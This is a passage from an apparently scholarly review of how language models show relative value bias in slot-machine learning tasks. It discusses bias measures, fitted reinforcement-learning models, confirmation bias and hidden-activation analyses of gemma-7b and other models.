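excess = (errors on incongruent trials − errors on congruent trials) / (number of congruent and incongruent trials)

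Errors on congruent trials cancel errors on incongruent ones. A model that guessed every time would have a rate of 0.5, well below the ideal in HW2023a, even though it would get half the incongruent choices wrong. A rate at or below the ideal can therefore come from a model that chooses well or from a biased model that also makes many random mistakes. Guessing leaves the measure unchanged only in HW2023b, where the ideal rate is 0.5.

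### How broad the bias was

Hayes and colleagues report signs of relative value encoding in four of the five tasks, but that count depends on the comparison prompt. With the standard prompt, the bias was significant in only two tasks, HW2023a and HW2023b.

B2018 came close to being a third. Its 95% confidence interval with the standard prompt ran from 0.623 to 0.662, so it only just included the ideal rate of 0.625. Since random errors pull the rate down in this task, some bias may well have been present. In V2023 the measure uses only one incongruent pair, a machine that pays 40% of the time against one that pays 60%. The significant result with the comparison prompt implies an error rate of at least 15% on that pair, which is low compared with the 80% in HW2023a. A tendency to give more weight to payoffs that confirm earlier choices could also produce this result without relative encoding,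 as the fitted learning models show.

The rates are averages over four models, so a dagger in the table does not mean that every model was biased in that task. Invalid answers are a smaller concern, because the researchers discarded only 1.36% of all choices for not following the required format, and most of these came from BP2023, the task that could not show a harmful bias.

### Machines that win often but pay less

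HW2023b adds a situation that the first test lacked. In two of its four pairs, the machine that wins most rounds is not the one that pays more on average:

- One machine always pays $26. Its neighbour pays $27 in 80% of rounds and $12 in the rest, for an average of $24.
- Another machine always pays $28. Its neighbour pays $27 in 80% of rounds and $42 in the rest, for an average of $30.

The models tended to favour the frequent winners, the $24 and $28 machines, as people had in the original experiment. This is why Hayes and colleagues define relative value by how most of an option's outcomes compare with its neighbour's, rather than by which option has the higher average. Under this definition, two of the eight incongruent pairs in HW2023b are original pairs, which the model had seen throughout the learning phase, so a wrong choice there is not a failure to transfer what it learned to a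 new pair.

The preference helps to distinguish forms of relative coding that the first test could not. If a learner only subtracts the pair's average from each payoff, the steady $26 machine scores +1 on average and the frequent winner −1, so the better-paying machine stays ahead. Range normalisation within each round gives 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, whatever the margin. The frequent winner then averages 0.8 and the steady machine 0.2, although the frequent winner pays $2 less on average. Counting the rounds won leads to the same choice. If relative coding is behind the preference, it must discard the size of the margins, as range normalisation and counting wins both do.

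A model could also prefer frequent winners without any relative coding, however, by neglecting rare payoffs. Suppose a player values each machine by its most common payoff and never compares machines within a round. This player would value the first pair at $27 and $26 and the second at $28 and $27, and so would prefer the frequent winner both times. Over all 16 relevant pairs in HW2023b, such a player would choose the option with higher relative value at a rate of 0.656. The four models averaged only 0.577 with the standard prompt, so neglect of rare payoffs could account for all of their excess over the ideal rate in this task.

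The same objection applies to B2018, where a machine that loses €1 a quarter of the time and one that wins €1 a quarter of the time both usually pay nothing. The player who goes by the most common payoff would have a rate of 0.875 in that task, which is higher than the models' rates even with the comparison prompt.

Other experiments suggest that models of this generation did neglect rare payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash choose 100 times between the same two options, with both payoffs shown after every choice. In one task, the first option always paid 0, while the second paid 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 points in the rest, for an average of −0.1. The models chose the second option 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it was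 shown the record of past rounds, while people chose it 71% of the time. With the signs reversed, the second option lost 1 point in 90% of rounds and won 10 in the rest, for an average of 0.1. The models chose it 14% to 49% of the time, and people chose it 28% of the time.

In both tasks, the models mostly chose the option that won most rounds, even though its average payoff was lower. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to recency. On average over their four tasks, the models' choices matched whichever option had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. After a rare payoff, the models reacted strongly for one round, then went back to choosing as if it had not happened, even when every prompt contained the full record.

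Recency could explain much of the preference for frequent winners in HW2023b, since the frequent winner usually won the last round in the record. It does not explain the results for HW2023a. Every payoff in that task falls within a few dollars of the machine's average, so the $18 machine's latest payoff is usually lower than the $21 machine's, and a model that relied only on the latest payoffs would usually favor the $21 machine. Neglect of rare payoffs does not explain the results either, because each machine's typical payoff is also its average. HW2023a therefore provides the cleanest evidence in the study that a model's choices depend on what a machine was paired with. It is also the task from the first test, so the larger study did more to show the bias in other models than to establish it in other tasks with a neutral record.

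### How the most accurate model could be the most biased

GPT-4 had the highest transfer accuracy of the four models, 0.847 across all tasks and both prompts, but Hayes and colleagues write that it also showed the strongest relative value bias overall. Both can be true because the bias measure depends on where a model makes its mistakes, while accuracy reflects only how many it makes.

Suppose an imaginary model playing HW2023a chooses correctly in every pair except the three incongruent ones with a $3 difference. It gets 25 of 28 choices right, an accuracy of 0.89, but it picks the machine with higher relative value in 13 of the 16 relevant pairs, a rate of 0.81, which is far above the ideal of 0.625. A second imaginary model is right 64% of the time on every type of pair. It makes more than three times as many mistakes as the first, but its rate is only 0.54, so by this measure it shows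 no bias.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B had differed in much the same way in the first test. Consistent errors are easier to see in a model that makes few random ones.

GPT-4's bias was perhaps the most consistent of the four models, but it may not have led to the largest individual mistakes. Hayes and colleagues name only the other three models as strongly preferring $18 to $33 with the comparison prompt. An application that uses one of those models to make financial choices could therefore lose more money than it would with GPT-4.

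V2023 gave the weakest evidence of relative encoding and was the only task with just two learning contexts, so a smaller experiment tested whether the bias requires more than two. The researchers gave GPT-4 a version of HW2023a with only two pairs, $15 with $18 and $21 with $24, and ran it 30 times with each prompt. Three answers to the critical question were invalid. In the other 57 runs, GPT-4 showed the bias almost every time, choosing the $21 machine over the $18 one only once.

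Half of those runs used the comparison prompt, so a strong bias in them would be unsurprising. But GPT-4 answered correctly only once in the whole experiment, so it must also have chosen wrongly in at least 26 of the valid runs with the standard prompt. Guessing would almost never produce such a result. The bias is also unlikely to come from a model losing track of many machines in a long record, since this record had only four. However, the check covered only one model and one critical pair, whose payoffs differed by only $3, the gap at which GPT-4 Turbo had already done worst.

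Hayes and colleagues suggest, based on GPT-4's results, that the bias may grow with a model's capacity, at least up to a point. Their data support this only weakly. A more capable model makes fewer random errors, which in most of these tasks would raise its measured bias even if its underlying tendency to follow relative value were no stronger. The comparison also includes only four models from three developers, and the models differ in much more than capacity.

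Later work suggests that training also matters. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two gambles, and in some conditions showed them only a history of 20 or 100 payoffs for each gamble. When working from histories, the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the choices of a payoff-maximising agent, while conversational models moved much further away. After comparing open models with different training, Ge and colleagues identified training in mathematical reasoning as a key difference between the two groups. The experiment did not measure relative value bias, because it did not pair each gamble with a fixed alternative and had no transfer test. But a model that works out averages from a payoff history would also have the information it needs to choose the $21 machine.

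## Fitting learning models to the choices

A language model's choice rate reflects its tendency to follow relative value, but also random errors, position preferences and incomplete learning. To separate these influences, Hayes and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices in all five tasks. A learning model is a short set of formulas that turns a sequence of payoffs into a probability for each choice. Fitting it means searching for the values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make the observed choices most probable.

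### Three equations

The first equation turns a payoff into a subjective value, v:

v = (1 − ω) · x_abs + ω · x_rel

Both x terms are range-normalised scores between 0 and 1. The absolute score, x_abs, scales the payoff to the range of all payoffs so far in the session, while the relative score, x_rel, uses only the range of the current round. The relative encoding parameter, ω (omega), is the weight on the relative score. The neighbouring payoff has no effect when ω is 0, and the model uses only the relative score when ω is 1. Bavard and colleagues had fitted a similar mixture to people's choices, and *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, a later study of people, uses the same formula.

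The relative score in a pair is always 1 or 0, so the equation shrinks the absolute score a little and adds a fixed bonus of ω if the option wins the round.

The second equation updates the expectancy Q, the learning model's running estimate of what a machine is worth:

Q_new = Q_old + α · (v − Q_old)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the actual and expected values. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the fraction of that gap each update closes. Every machine's estimate starts at 0.5, and because the record includes both payoffs, each round updates the estimates for both machines in the pair. A high learning rate gives recent rounds most of the weight. With α = 0.5, the last three rounds of a pair determine seven eighths of the estimate.

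The third equation, known as the softmax rule, turns expectancies into choice probabilities:

P(i) = exp(β · Q_i + b · δ_i) / Σ_k exp(β · Q_k + b · δ_k)

P(i) is the probability of choosing option i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options on offer. The inverse temperature, β (beta), controls how closely choices follow the expectancies. When β is 0, choices are random, and when it is high, even a small advantage in expectancy decides the choice. The indicator δ (delta) is 1 for the option named first in the prompt and 0 for the others, so b measures a preference for the first-named option.

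That preference was large, with an average b of 1.178. A language model with equal expectancies for two machines would therefore pick the first-named one about 76% of the time. The average β in the transfer test was 11.1, so being named first had the same effect as an extra 0.106 of expectancy. In HW2023a, where average payoffs ranged from $15 to $36, that equals nearly $3 under purely absolute coding, as much as the gap between neighbouring machines. With the order shuffled, this preference made close choices much noisier without favouring the local winners.

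Newer models show similar preferences. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two options with equal odds of winning. They almost always began with the option labelled X, and early wins then reinforced the choice. An early preference cannot reinforce itself this way in Hayes and colleagues' tasks, because the model's choices do not affect the record.

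### How much relative weight reverses a choice

Payoffs in HW2023a run from about $12 to $39, a range of $27. On that scale the $18 machine has an absolute score of 6/27, or 0.222, and the $21 machine has 9/27, or 0.333. The $18 machine nearly always beat its neighbour, so its relative score is 1, while the $21 machine's is 0. The first equation gives them these values:

- $18 machine: 0.222 · (1 − ω) + ω
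- $21 machine: 0.333 · (1 − ω)

The order flips once ω exceeds 0.10. For a local winner that pays d dollars less than a local loser, the threshold is d / (27 + d). The table compares the $18 machine with three local losers, using the average ω that Hayes and colleagues found with each prompt.

| $18 winner against | ω needed to reverse the order | Values at ω = 0.109 (standard prompt) | Values at ω = 0.257 (comparison prompt) |
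|---|---|---|---|
| $21 loser | 0.10 | 0.307 and 0.297 | 0.422 and 0.248 |
| $27 loser | 0.25 | 0.307 and 0.495 | 0.422 and 0.413 |
| $33 loser | 0.36 | 0.307 and 0.693 | 0.422 and 0.578 |

A small ω can reverse the order of two values without producing much of a preference. At the standard prompt's average ω, the $18 machine's value is only 0.01 higher than the $21 machine's. With β at 11.1 and no position preference, the softmax rule gives a 53% chance of choosing the $18 machine. At the comparison prompt's average ω, the chance is 87%.

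Each average covers 20 combinations of task and model, including those from V2023, where the estimates did not consistently exceed zero, so the averages do not describe any particular model or task. The 95% confidence interval for the average ω was 0.058 to 0.160 with the standard prompt and 0.173 to 0.340 with the comparison prompt. Even the upper end of the second interval is too low to make the $18 machine worth more than the $33 one, yet three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine with that prompt. Their choices in HW2023a must reflect a higher ω than the average, the effects of other parameters, or something that the equations leave out.

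The same ω also affects choices differently in different tasks, because the absolute score depends on the overall range. If HW2023a had one more pair with payoffs up to $102, the range would grow to $90, and the $18 machine would score higher than the $27 one once ω passed 0.09 instead of 0.25. Bavard and colleagues found an average ω of about 0.5 in people, but they used different tasks and different formulas for both scores, so this does not show that people are two to five times as biased as language models.

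### Choosing among eight learning models

Hayes and colleagues compared eight versions of the learning model, which combine three yes-or-no choices:

- **Value:** ω is fixed at 0 (the ABS models) or free to vary (the REL models).
- **Learning rate:** the model has one rate, or separate rates for outcomes that confirm and contradict its expectations.
- **Inverse temperature:** the model has one β, or separate ones for the learning phase and the transfer test.

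They fitted each version separately to every combination of task, language model and prompt, pooling the choices from all 30 runs. More parameters always allow at least as close a fit, so they ranked the versions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

BIC = k · ln(N) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, N the number of choices, and L the probability of the observed choices under the best parameter values. A lower BIC is better. HW2023a has 30 runs of 88 choices, or 2,640 choices before invalid answers are removed, so an extra parameter such as ω lowers the BIC only if it makes the observed choices at least about 50 times as probable.

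REL models fit best more often than ABS models in every task except V2023. Models with two learning rates, two inverse temperatures or both also fit better than the simpler ones more often than not.

To check whether this procedure could identify the right version, the researchers simulated choices from each of the eight and then fitted all eight to the simulated data. The BIC picked the version that had generated the data 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. When it was wrong, it nearly always chose a simpler version with the correct kind of value, so it confused absolute with partly relative value in far fewer than 34% of cases. The check shows that the eight versions can be told apart, but it did not test learning models outside the set.

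They also cross-validated each version by fitting it to 29 runs and predicting the choices in the remaining one, for each run in turn. The rankings were very similar. This check is useful because the BIC treats every choice as separate evidence, even though the transfer choices in a run all depend on the same record. Cross-validation holds out whole runs instead, but it still tests predictions only for new payoffs in the same task with the same prompt.

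None of the eight fitted models averages the whole record of payoffs, although Hayes and colleagues point out that averaging would solve the task. All eight use fixed learning rates, so they always give more weight to recent payoffs. With averaging, each new payoff changes the estimate less as the record grows. The fitted models might approximate that steadiness with a low learning rate for surprising outcomes, in which case the low rate would not reflect a bias against those outcomes.

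### Confirmation bias as a rival explanation

The fitted learning rates suggest another way a model could come to prefer local winners. An outcome is confirmatory if the chosen machine pays more than expected or the unchosen one pays less than expected, and disconfirmatory in the opposite cases. The average learning rate was 0.488 for confirmatory outcomes and 0.155 for disconfirmatory ones with the standard prompt, and 0.512 and 0.178 with the comparison prompt.

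Hayes and colleagues took this idea from Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, who had adapted it from research on people. Schubert's team first had Anthropic's Claude 1.2 play slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Its record of past payoffs listed only those from the machines it had chosen. The fitted learning rate was 0.86 for payoffs above expectation and 0.08 for payoffs below it. Seven other language models also learned more from good surprises than from bad ones.

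When the record also listed what the other machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, with bad surprises counting more than good ones. Schubert and colleagues found that two learning rates, one for confirmatory and one for disconfirmatory outcomes, described these choices better than four separate rates. Hayes and colleagues adopted this pair of rates.

Unequal rates can produce the bias in V2023 with no relative encoding. The critical choice in that task is between the better machine of one pair, which pays 1 point 40% of the time, and the worse machine of the other, which does so 60% of the time. Suppose that the player always chose the first during learning and never the second. The first machine's wins and the second machine's losses are then confirmatory and count for more. An expectancy settles where the upward and downward updates balance on average:

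- 40% machine: (0.488 × 0.4) / (0.488 × 0.4 + 0.155 × 0.6) = 0.68
- 60% machine: (0.155 × 0.6) / (0.155 × 0.6 + 0.488 × 0.4) = 0.32

The worse-paying machine ends up with more than twice the expectancy of the better one. The worse machine gets the higher expectancy when the confirmatory learning rate is more than 1.5 times the disconfirmatory rate, and the fitted rates differ by a factor of about three.

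V2023 is a poor test of relative encoding for another reason. When one machine pays a point and the other pays nothing, their scores are 1 and 0 in both absolute and relative terms, so changing ω makes no difference. When both pay the same, the range is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. If the payoffs are independent, such ties occur in 58% of rounds. Any effect of ω therefore depends on the rule the modeller adds for ties, so the absolute models' success in this task is weak evidence that the language models valued payoffs absolutely.

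Confirmation bias has much less effect in HW2023a, because each machine's payoffs barely vary. With the average fitted learning rates, the $18 machine's expectancy settles about 45 cents above its true average and the $21 machine's about 45 cents below, which still leaves the $21 machine's expectancy well above the other's.

An absolute learner could still go wrong because of its starting expectancy of 0.5, which corresponds to $25.50 on the $12 to $39 scale. Both machines pay less than that. The player chooses the $18 machine, so its low payoffs are disconfirmatory and its expectancy falls slowly. Low payoffs from the unchosen $21 machine are confirmatory, so its expectancy falls quickly. After 15 rounds at a disconfirmatory rate of 0.155, only 8% of the $18 machine's initial error remains, or about 60 cents. At a rate of 0.05, 46% would remain, or about $3.50, which is enough to put the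 $18 machine ahead.

This may partly explain why the fullest absolute model reproduced some of the bias. Hayes and colleagues attribute its partial success to its two learning rates, which make it repeat earlier choices, but they report that the bias it produced was clearly too small. Slow learning cannot explain every reversal. The $24 and $27 machines lie on either side of $25.50, so slow learning can at most bring their expectancies close together, yet GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the $24 machine in the first test. Hayes and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias can account for V2023 but that the other tasks require relative encoding. The payoffs in HW2023a support that conclusion, at least among the explanations they compared.

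### Whether the record shows the choices

Confirmation bias depends on knowing which machine the player chose. The fitted learning models received this information, but the language models apparently did not. The record in the first test did not mark the model's pick, so Hayes and colleagues could rule out habit. They describe the standard record in the larger study as a neutral list of both outcomes, and the comparison prompt as the same except for the added comparisons.

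Schubert and colleagues worded their prompts differently. In the version with both payoffs, a line stated that "you played Machine H", what it earned, and what Machine E would have earned. When some lines in another experiment described someone else playing instead, Claude 1.2 learned from those lines too, but a single learning rate fitted them better than separate rates for good and bad surprises. For the model's own choices, the rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones.

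Hayes and colleagues found a ratio of about three to one between the two learning rates with a neutral record. If language models learn asymmetrically only when the record describes the choices as their own, the rates should have been roughly equal. The experiments used different language models and tasks, so the results do not strictly conflict, but they make it doubtful that the asymmetry has the same cause in both studies. A literal tendency to favour evidence for one's own past choices cannot explain the asymmetry with a neutral record, because none of the choices are presented as the model's.

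A language model could do something similar without a record of its choices. It could work out from the payoffs which machine in a pair looks better, then give more weight to the rounds that support that judgement. This requires comparing each machine with its neighbour, and a payoff of 1 point would count for more if it came from the machine that looks better. That is also a context effect, even though the payoff keeps its absolute size. The difference between the two explanations is then whether the neighbour affects a machine's value by rescaling its payoffs or by changing how much each one counts.

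A direct test would keep every payoff the same and change only which machine the record marks as chosen. If the marks shifted the transfer choices, that would support confirmation bias as the explanation. If the preference for local winners stayed the same whichever machine was marked, that would be evidence against an explanation based on past choices.

Even a real asymmetry may not be a defect. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in the same kinds of task. The networks developed the same asymmetries and earned more than either Claude or people. Those tasks had no transfer test, so the networks lost no earnings by undervaluing a machine they had stopped choosing.

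### Do language models learn from rewards at all?

The fitted equations come from reinforcement learning, in which rewards make some actions more likely and others less likely. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, question whether language models learn this way when they improve with experience in the prompt. They gave models records of earlier attempts at a task and varied the scores shown with them. The records had true scores, flipped scores that made the best attempts look worst, random scores, or no scores.

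A record of earlier attempts helped Qwen-3.5-9B almost equally in every condition on two sets of programming problems and a text-based science simulation. On the programming problems, the model did slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones, but still much better than with no record.

A second experiment gave six models a fixed set of attempts and changed only the scores. True scores led to better results than each of random scores, flipped scores and no record in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and programming problem. This count probably understates the effect of rewards because it excludes ties, and a problem that a model solves equally well with any scores cannot show sensitivity to them.

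The scores did affect the models' answers. Kwon and colleagues measured how likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to reproduce an attempt from the record, and found that a high score raised the probability and a low score reduced it. The effect of a score was at most about 14% of the effect of including the attempt at all. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the share of answers that reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%, several times the effect of any change in its score.

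These results have little direct bearing on bandit tasks. A model can learn from the code in an earlier program even without its score, but a slot machine named with a random letter offers nothing to imitate. In Hayes and colleagues' tasks, only the payoffs show which machine is better, so a language model that ignored them could do no better than chance. The models in the larger study did much better than chance, so language models can use rewards in context when they have no other useful information.

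The findings could matter more for an agent whose record describes its past actions in detail. Such an agent might repeat an action because it appears in the record, especially near the end, and the reward might have little influence. Exposure alone cannot explain relative value bias in the slot-machine tasks, because both machines in a pair appear equally often. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in the prompt.

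### Encoding or readout

In people, encoding has a fairly clear meaning. A person sees a payoff, forms some representation of it, and must rely on whatever remains of that representation during the transfer test. A language model processes the whole record again for each choice, so it doesn't carry an expectancy from round 14 to round 15, although the update equation might suggest that it does.

The equation can fit anyway, because repeated updating with a single learning rate gives exactly the same result as a weighted sum of all the values in the record, with smaller weights for older ones. A person who updates an estimate after every round and a program that computes the sum once at the end would make identical choices, so fitting the equation to those choices can't distinguish between them.

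The human evidence for relative encoding does not carry over easily to language models. Bavard and colleagues rejected an account in which people rescale values only when choosing. That account fails because it gives the chooser no access to the alternatives originally paired with an option. A language model still has those alternatives in its prompt when it chooses, so it could keep every payoff unscaled and still let the original pairings influence the final comparison.

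The distinction between relative encoding and relative readout still applies within a single query. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are decoder models, which represent each piece of text using only that piece and the text before it. The record comes before the question, so its representation is the same whichever machines the prompt goes on to offer. Under relative encoding, this representation would already include how each payoff compares with its neighbour, whereas under relative readout the model would make that comparison only later, when it uses the record to answer.

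In the first test, the instruction to estimate each machine's payoff nearly eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's bias. The instruction came after the record and left the text before it unchanged, so the model must have represented a given record in the same way with and without the instruction. That representation must have included the dollar amounts, and the bias must depend at least partly on how the model used them afterwards.

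This counts against a literal reading of the first equation, which blends absolute and relative value into one number. A value of 0.422 could belong to an $18 winner or to a loser that pays more than $27, so a model that had kept only that number could not have recovered the dollars. GPT-4 Turbo may have represented both quantities separately and relied on one or the other depending on the question. Or it may have represented only the dollars and compared them later. Its better choices when each payoff had its own line do not show which explanation is right, because changing the record could have affected either how the model represented the payoffs or how it compared them later.

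The order of the text also limits where a relative code could appear. When a line gives machine B's payoff before machine E's, the representation of B's number cannot reflect E's payoff in that round, because the model has not processed it yet. Any comparison of the two payoffs has to appear at E's number or later, where researchers with access to the model's internal activations could look for it.

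A good fit still rules out some possible mechanisms. Any account of these choices has to explain why a machine's earlier pairing affects them, as well as the dollar amounts. But ω describes a language model together with a prompt. Adding comparisons to the record more than doubled the average ω without changing any model's weights. Schubert and colleagues similarly warn that some other process could have produced their learning rates. They propose disabling the units that represent negative prediction errors, or swapping their activations with those for positive ones, to test whether the choices change as the equations predict.

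## Hidden activations and the origin of the bias

Researchers with access to a language model's weights can study the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, as well as its choices. Hayes and colleagues did this with gemma-7b, an open model from Google with 7 billion weights. They used the version that had only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next piece of text. The four models in their main experiments had all been trained further to follow instructions or chat, so with gemma-7b they could also check whether the bias depends on that training.

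### The choices of a model without chat tuning

Gemma-7b played HW2023a, the task with four pairs of machines that pay $15 to $36 on average. It played ten rounds per pair instead of 15 and completed 100 runs with each prompt. A pretrained model continues text and has not been trained to answer questions, so each prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "I would choose slot machine", and the next letter counted as the choice.

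With the comparison prompt, gemma-7b chose the machine with higher relative value 91% of the time, above the ideal rate of 62.5%. Even if it made no mistakes on congruent pairs, it must have picked the worse-paying machine in about three quarters of the incongruent choices. With the standard prompt, the rate was 61%, slightly below the ideal.

The published paper describes these biases as robust. In the appendix to the earlier version, Hayes and colleagues more cautiously report that the standard prompt produced weak evidence of learning and "no obvious signs of relative value bias". The appendix fits the 61% better, although 61% does not rule out a bias. A model that was equally accurate on congruent and incongruent pairs would need 94% accuracy to reach 61%, and gemma-7b had learned too little for that to be likely. Random errors may have hidden a preference for local winners. Part of the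 explanation could also be that the congruent pairs are a little easier, since their payoffs differ by $9 on average, compared with $7 for the incongruent pairs.

Pretraining alone can therefore produce a model that follows comparisons stated in the prompt, even when doing so loses money. It is much less clear whether gemma-7b made such comparisons when the prompt did not state them.

### What the activations tracked

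A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer of the model updates these lists using information from earlier tokens. In gemma-7b, each list has 3,072 numbers, and each position in the list is called a hidden unit. The final layer's list for the last token determines what the model writes next.

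Hayes and colleagues recorded that list at the word "machine", just before the model named its choice. With 28 choices in each of 100 runs, they had 2,800 readings of every unit for each prompt. They then fitted a separate linear regression to each unit, which finds the straight-line relationship that best predicts its activation from two other quantities:

activation = a + b_abs · D_abs + b_rel · D_rel

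D_abs is the first machine's average payoff minus the second's, divided by the $21 range of averages. D_rel is the first machine's relative value minus the second's, where a local winner has a relative value of 1 and a local loser has 0. If the $18 winner comes first and the $27 loser second, D_abs is −0.43 and D_rel is 1. The slopes b_abs and b_rel measure how much the activation changes with each difference when the other stays the same. Across the 28 pairs, the two differences correlate at only about 0.2, so their effects can be estimated separately.

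With two slopes for each of 3,072 units, some would look significant by chance. Hayes and colleagues therefore counted a slope as significant only if the probability of getting one that large by chance was below about 1.6 in ten million.

| What the unit tracked | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value only | 481 (16%) | 0 (0%) |
| Relative value only | 11 (0.4%) | 2,140 (70%) |
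| Both | 106 (3%) | 59 (2%) |
| Neither | 2,474 (81%) | 873 (28%) |

Stating the comparisons raised the share of units that tracked relative value from 3% to 72% and lowered the share that tracked absolute value from 19% to 2%. (The counts for relative value with the standard prompt total 117 units, which is closer to 4%.) The average size of the slopes changed in the same way, with absolute value having the larger effect under the standard prompt and relative value under the comparison prompt.

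So the prompt changed both the model's answer and its internal state just before it answered. But the regression does not show that the units represented value. With the comparison prompt, relative value predicted most of the relevant choices, so a unit that only encoded whether the model was about to pick the first or second machine would also track relative value. Adding the model's actual choice to the regression as a third predictor would help to distinguish units that encode value from units that encode the choice.

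In the earlier version of the study, Hayes and colleagues conclude that the comparison prompt suppressed information about absolute value in the model's hidden layers. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they examined only the final layer, at one token. Earlier layers could still have represented the dollar amounts, and the final layer could have represented them across many units that each fell below the strict threshold.

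The results also cannot distinguish relative encoding from relative readout, because gemma-7b had already processed the question by the last token. They come from one small model, and nobody changed the activations to see whether the choices changed too.

### Testing whether an internal signal causes the choice

A model can represent something without using it to choose. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-it, a later, tuned Google model, choose among three numbers to earn points, with a described pain or pleasure attached to one of them. A simple classifier could perfectly separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts using activations in the first two layers. This result is weak evidence about choice, since a classifier that only counted words also did fairly well. When Bianco and Shiller changed the activations along the line between pain and pleasure,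 the model's choices shifted most when the change was made in the fifteenth layer.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a similar gap in two reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. A standard estimate of how much each internal component contributed to a score did not predict the effect of intervening on that component. The rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03.

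The closest experiment to a test of relative value encoding is in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). They let Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete and found a direction in its activations, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the units, that predicted its preferences. They then added this pattern to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's, a method known as steering. As they moved from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the chance that the model chose the former task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23, but predictions from the activations generalised best at layer 32.

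A similar test of relative value could start with a model that clearly shows the bias with the standard prompt. Researchers would prepare two sets of records in which one machine always pays about $18. Its neighbour would pay $15 in one set and $21 in the other. Subtracting the average activations at the $18 payoffs in one set from those in the other would give a candidate direction for relative value, with absolute value held constant. Each line would have to list the neighbour's payoff first, since the model processes text in order. The researchers would also need to repeat the test at several payoff levels, in case the direction reflected the size of the neighbour's payoff instead of relative value.

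They could then remove the direction from the record and repeat the transfer test. If the direction causes the bias, the model should choose the $21 machine over the $18 one more often. Choices between two former winners, such as $18 and $30, should hardly change. If those choices got worse, the intervention would probably have damaged the model's general ability to use the payoffs.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, show that changing a model's stored activations can affect a later choice. Their models read passages about two "zones" with meaningless names. While a model processed the passages about one zone, the researchers steered its activations in a direction associated with good or bad feelings. They switched the steering off before asking where the model wanted to continue. The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored activations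 differed. In five of seven models, positive steering clearly made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. Relative encoding would require the same kind of effect, in which the stored representation of a payoff reflects how it compared with its alternatives and influences a later choice.

### Prediction errors in Llama 3

Other work has looked for the learning signal in the fitted equations, the prediction error. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a game in which it chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. In such a game, the prediction error has to include the value of the position that a move leads to:

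error = reward + γ · (value of the best next move) − (expected value of this move)

The discount factor γ (gamma) sets how much future rewards count. A learning model that used this error fitted Llama's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe activations as a set of features, few of which are active at a time. One feature, in block 34 of Llama's 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and its choices were less like the learning model's. When they instead switched off the feature in that block least related to the error, its choices did not become less like the learning model's. In a second task, Llama had to predict an agent's moves through a grid. Switching off four features related to the prediction error hurt its performance,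 while switching off unrelated features had little effect.

These results suggest that the update equation may describe something inside a language model as well as its choices. But neither task paired options in fixed contexts or had a transfer test, so the results don't show whether Llama computes errors from absolute or relative payoffs. Researchers could use the same method to test this. They could calculate prediction errors from both the absolute and the partly relative learning models in HW2023a, see which errors the features follow more closely, and switch those features off.

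Some of this research uses "value" to mean how likely a model is to answer a problem correctly, not how much reward it expects from an option. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified "value neurons" whose activations predict whether a model will answer correctly. Setting the top 1% of these neurons in a single layer to zero reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to 20%, averaged over the four layers tested. Zeroing random units had little effect. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, so zeroing them could do more general damage. Recall of facts changed little, which is some evidence against that.

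In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a similar signal in Qwen3-8B. Steering towards high value made the model more confident in its current approach and less likely to backtrack, but raising the value of an option listed in the prompt did not make the model pick it more often. An internal signal can therefore control one kind of behaviour without affecting choices between options.

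### Human text as the source

Language models learn from text written by people, who show relative value bias, so the models might simply copy it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, August 2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy other human biases when a prompt describes them.

In one experiment, the prompt introduced two currencies of equal worth and stated that people preferred one of them, for example by taking 11 units of it over 12 of the other. The models then chose between a lottery and a safe payment. When following the human preference did not lower the expected payoff, 37.5% of the simulated participants followed it. When it halved the expected payoff, 17% still did. The models copied about as much when the people had taken the larger amount, which showed no preference for either currency.

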